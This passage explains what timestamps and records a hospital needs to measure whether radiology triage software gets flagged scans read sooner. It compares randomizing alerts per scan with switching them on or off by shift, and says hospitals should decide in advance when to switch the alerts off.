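Measuring time saved after clearance requires more than a record of alerts. A hospital would need the following for every scan on the reading list, including those that the software doesn't analyze:

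| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| End of the scan, taken automatically from the scanner | Starts the patient's wait without the errors of hand-entered times |
| When the software received the images and when it sent an alert | Separates slow transfer from slow processing |
| When a radiologist first opened the scan | Ends the waiting time and shows how quickly radiologists respond to alerts |
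| When a radiologist signed the draft and final reports | Separates waiting from reading and from checks of residents' work |
| The software's result, or its failure to produce one, with the version and threshold | Keeps missed and unprocessed scans in the analysis |
| The physician's original priority | Shows whether the scan would have been near the front anyway |
| Number of scans waiting and radiologists reading | Lets other hospitals judge whether the result applies to them |
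| The diagnosis, including urgent conditions the software doesn't cover | Shows who gained time and who lost it |

For stroke and other emergencies, the log should also include when the treating team learned of the finding and when treatment started.

Some of this information is harder to collect than it seems, as the missing opening times in Chicago showed. Harrison.ai's offer to make results exportable would help, because a hospital has to match each result to its own timestamps. The FDA could adopt that idea without exempting anyone from review.

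A hospital can't tell from even a complete log how long a flagged scan would have waited without the software. For that, it needs a period without alerts. Hiding individual flags at random, as the Rochester trial did, is simple but slightly exaggerates the benefit, because scans with visible flags overtake those with hidden ones. In the busy one-radiologist department, if half of the flags were hidden, the two groups' waits would differ by 34 minutes. Compared with having no software, patients with visible flags would wait about 31 minutes less, and those with hidden flags would wait three minutes longer.

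Randomly switching the alerts on or off for whole shifts largely avoids this problem. The software would keep running in the background, so the hospital could compare flagged scans from both kinds of shift. The hospital could also see how much longer patients with unflagged scans waited when the alerts were on. But scans in the same shift share a queue, so the hospital would need more scans for a reliable answer. A registry could solve this by pooling data from several hospitals, as long as it also recorded their workloads.

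Someone also has to act on the results. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals to decide before installing a device how they will detect failures and who can take it offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital using triage software could decide in advance to change or switch off the alerts if, after three months, staff were not opening flagged scans sooner than in the shifts without alerts.
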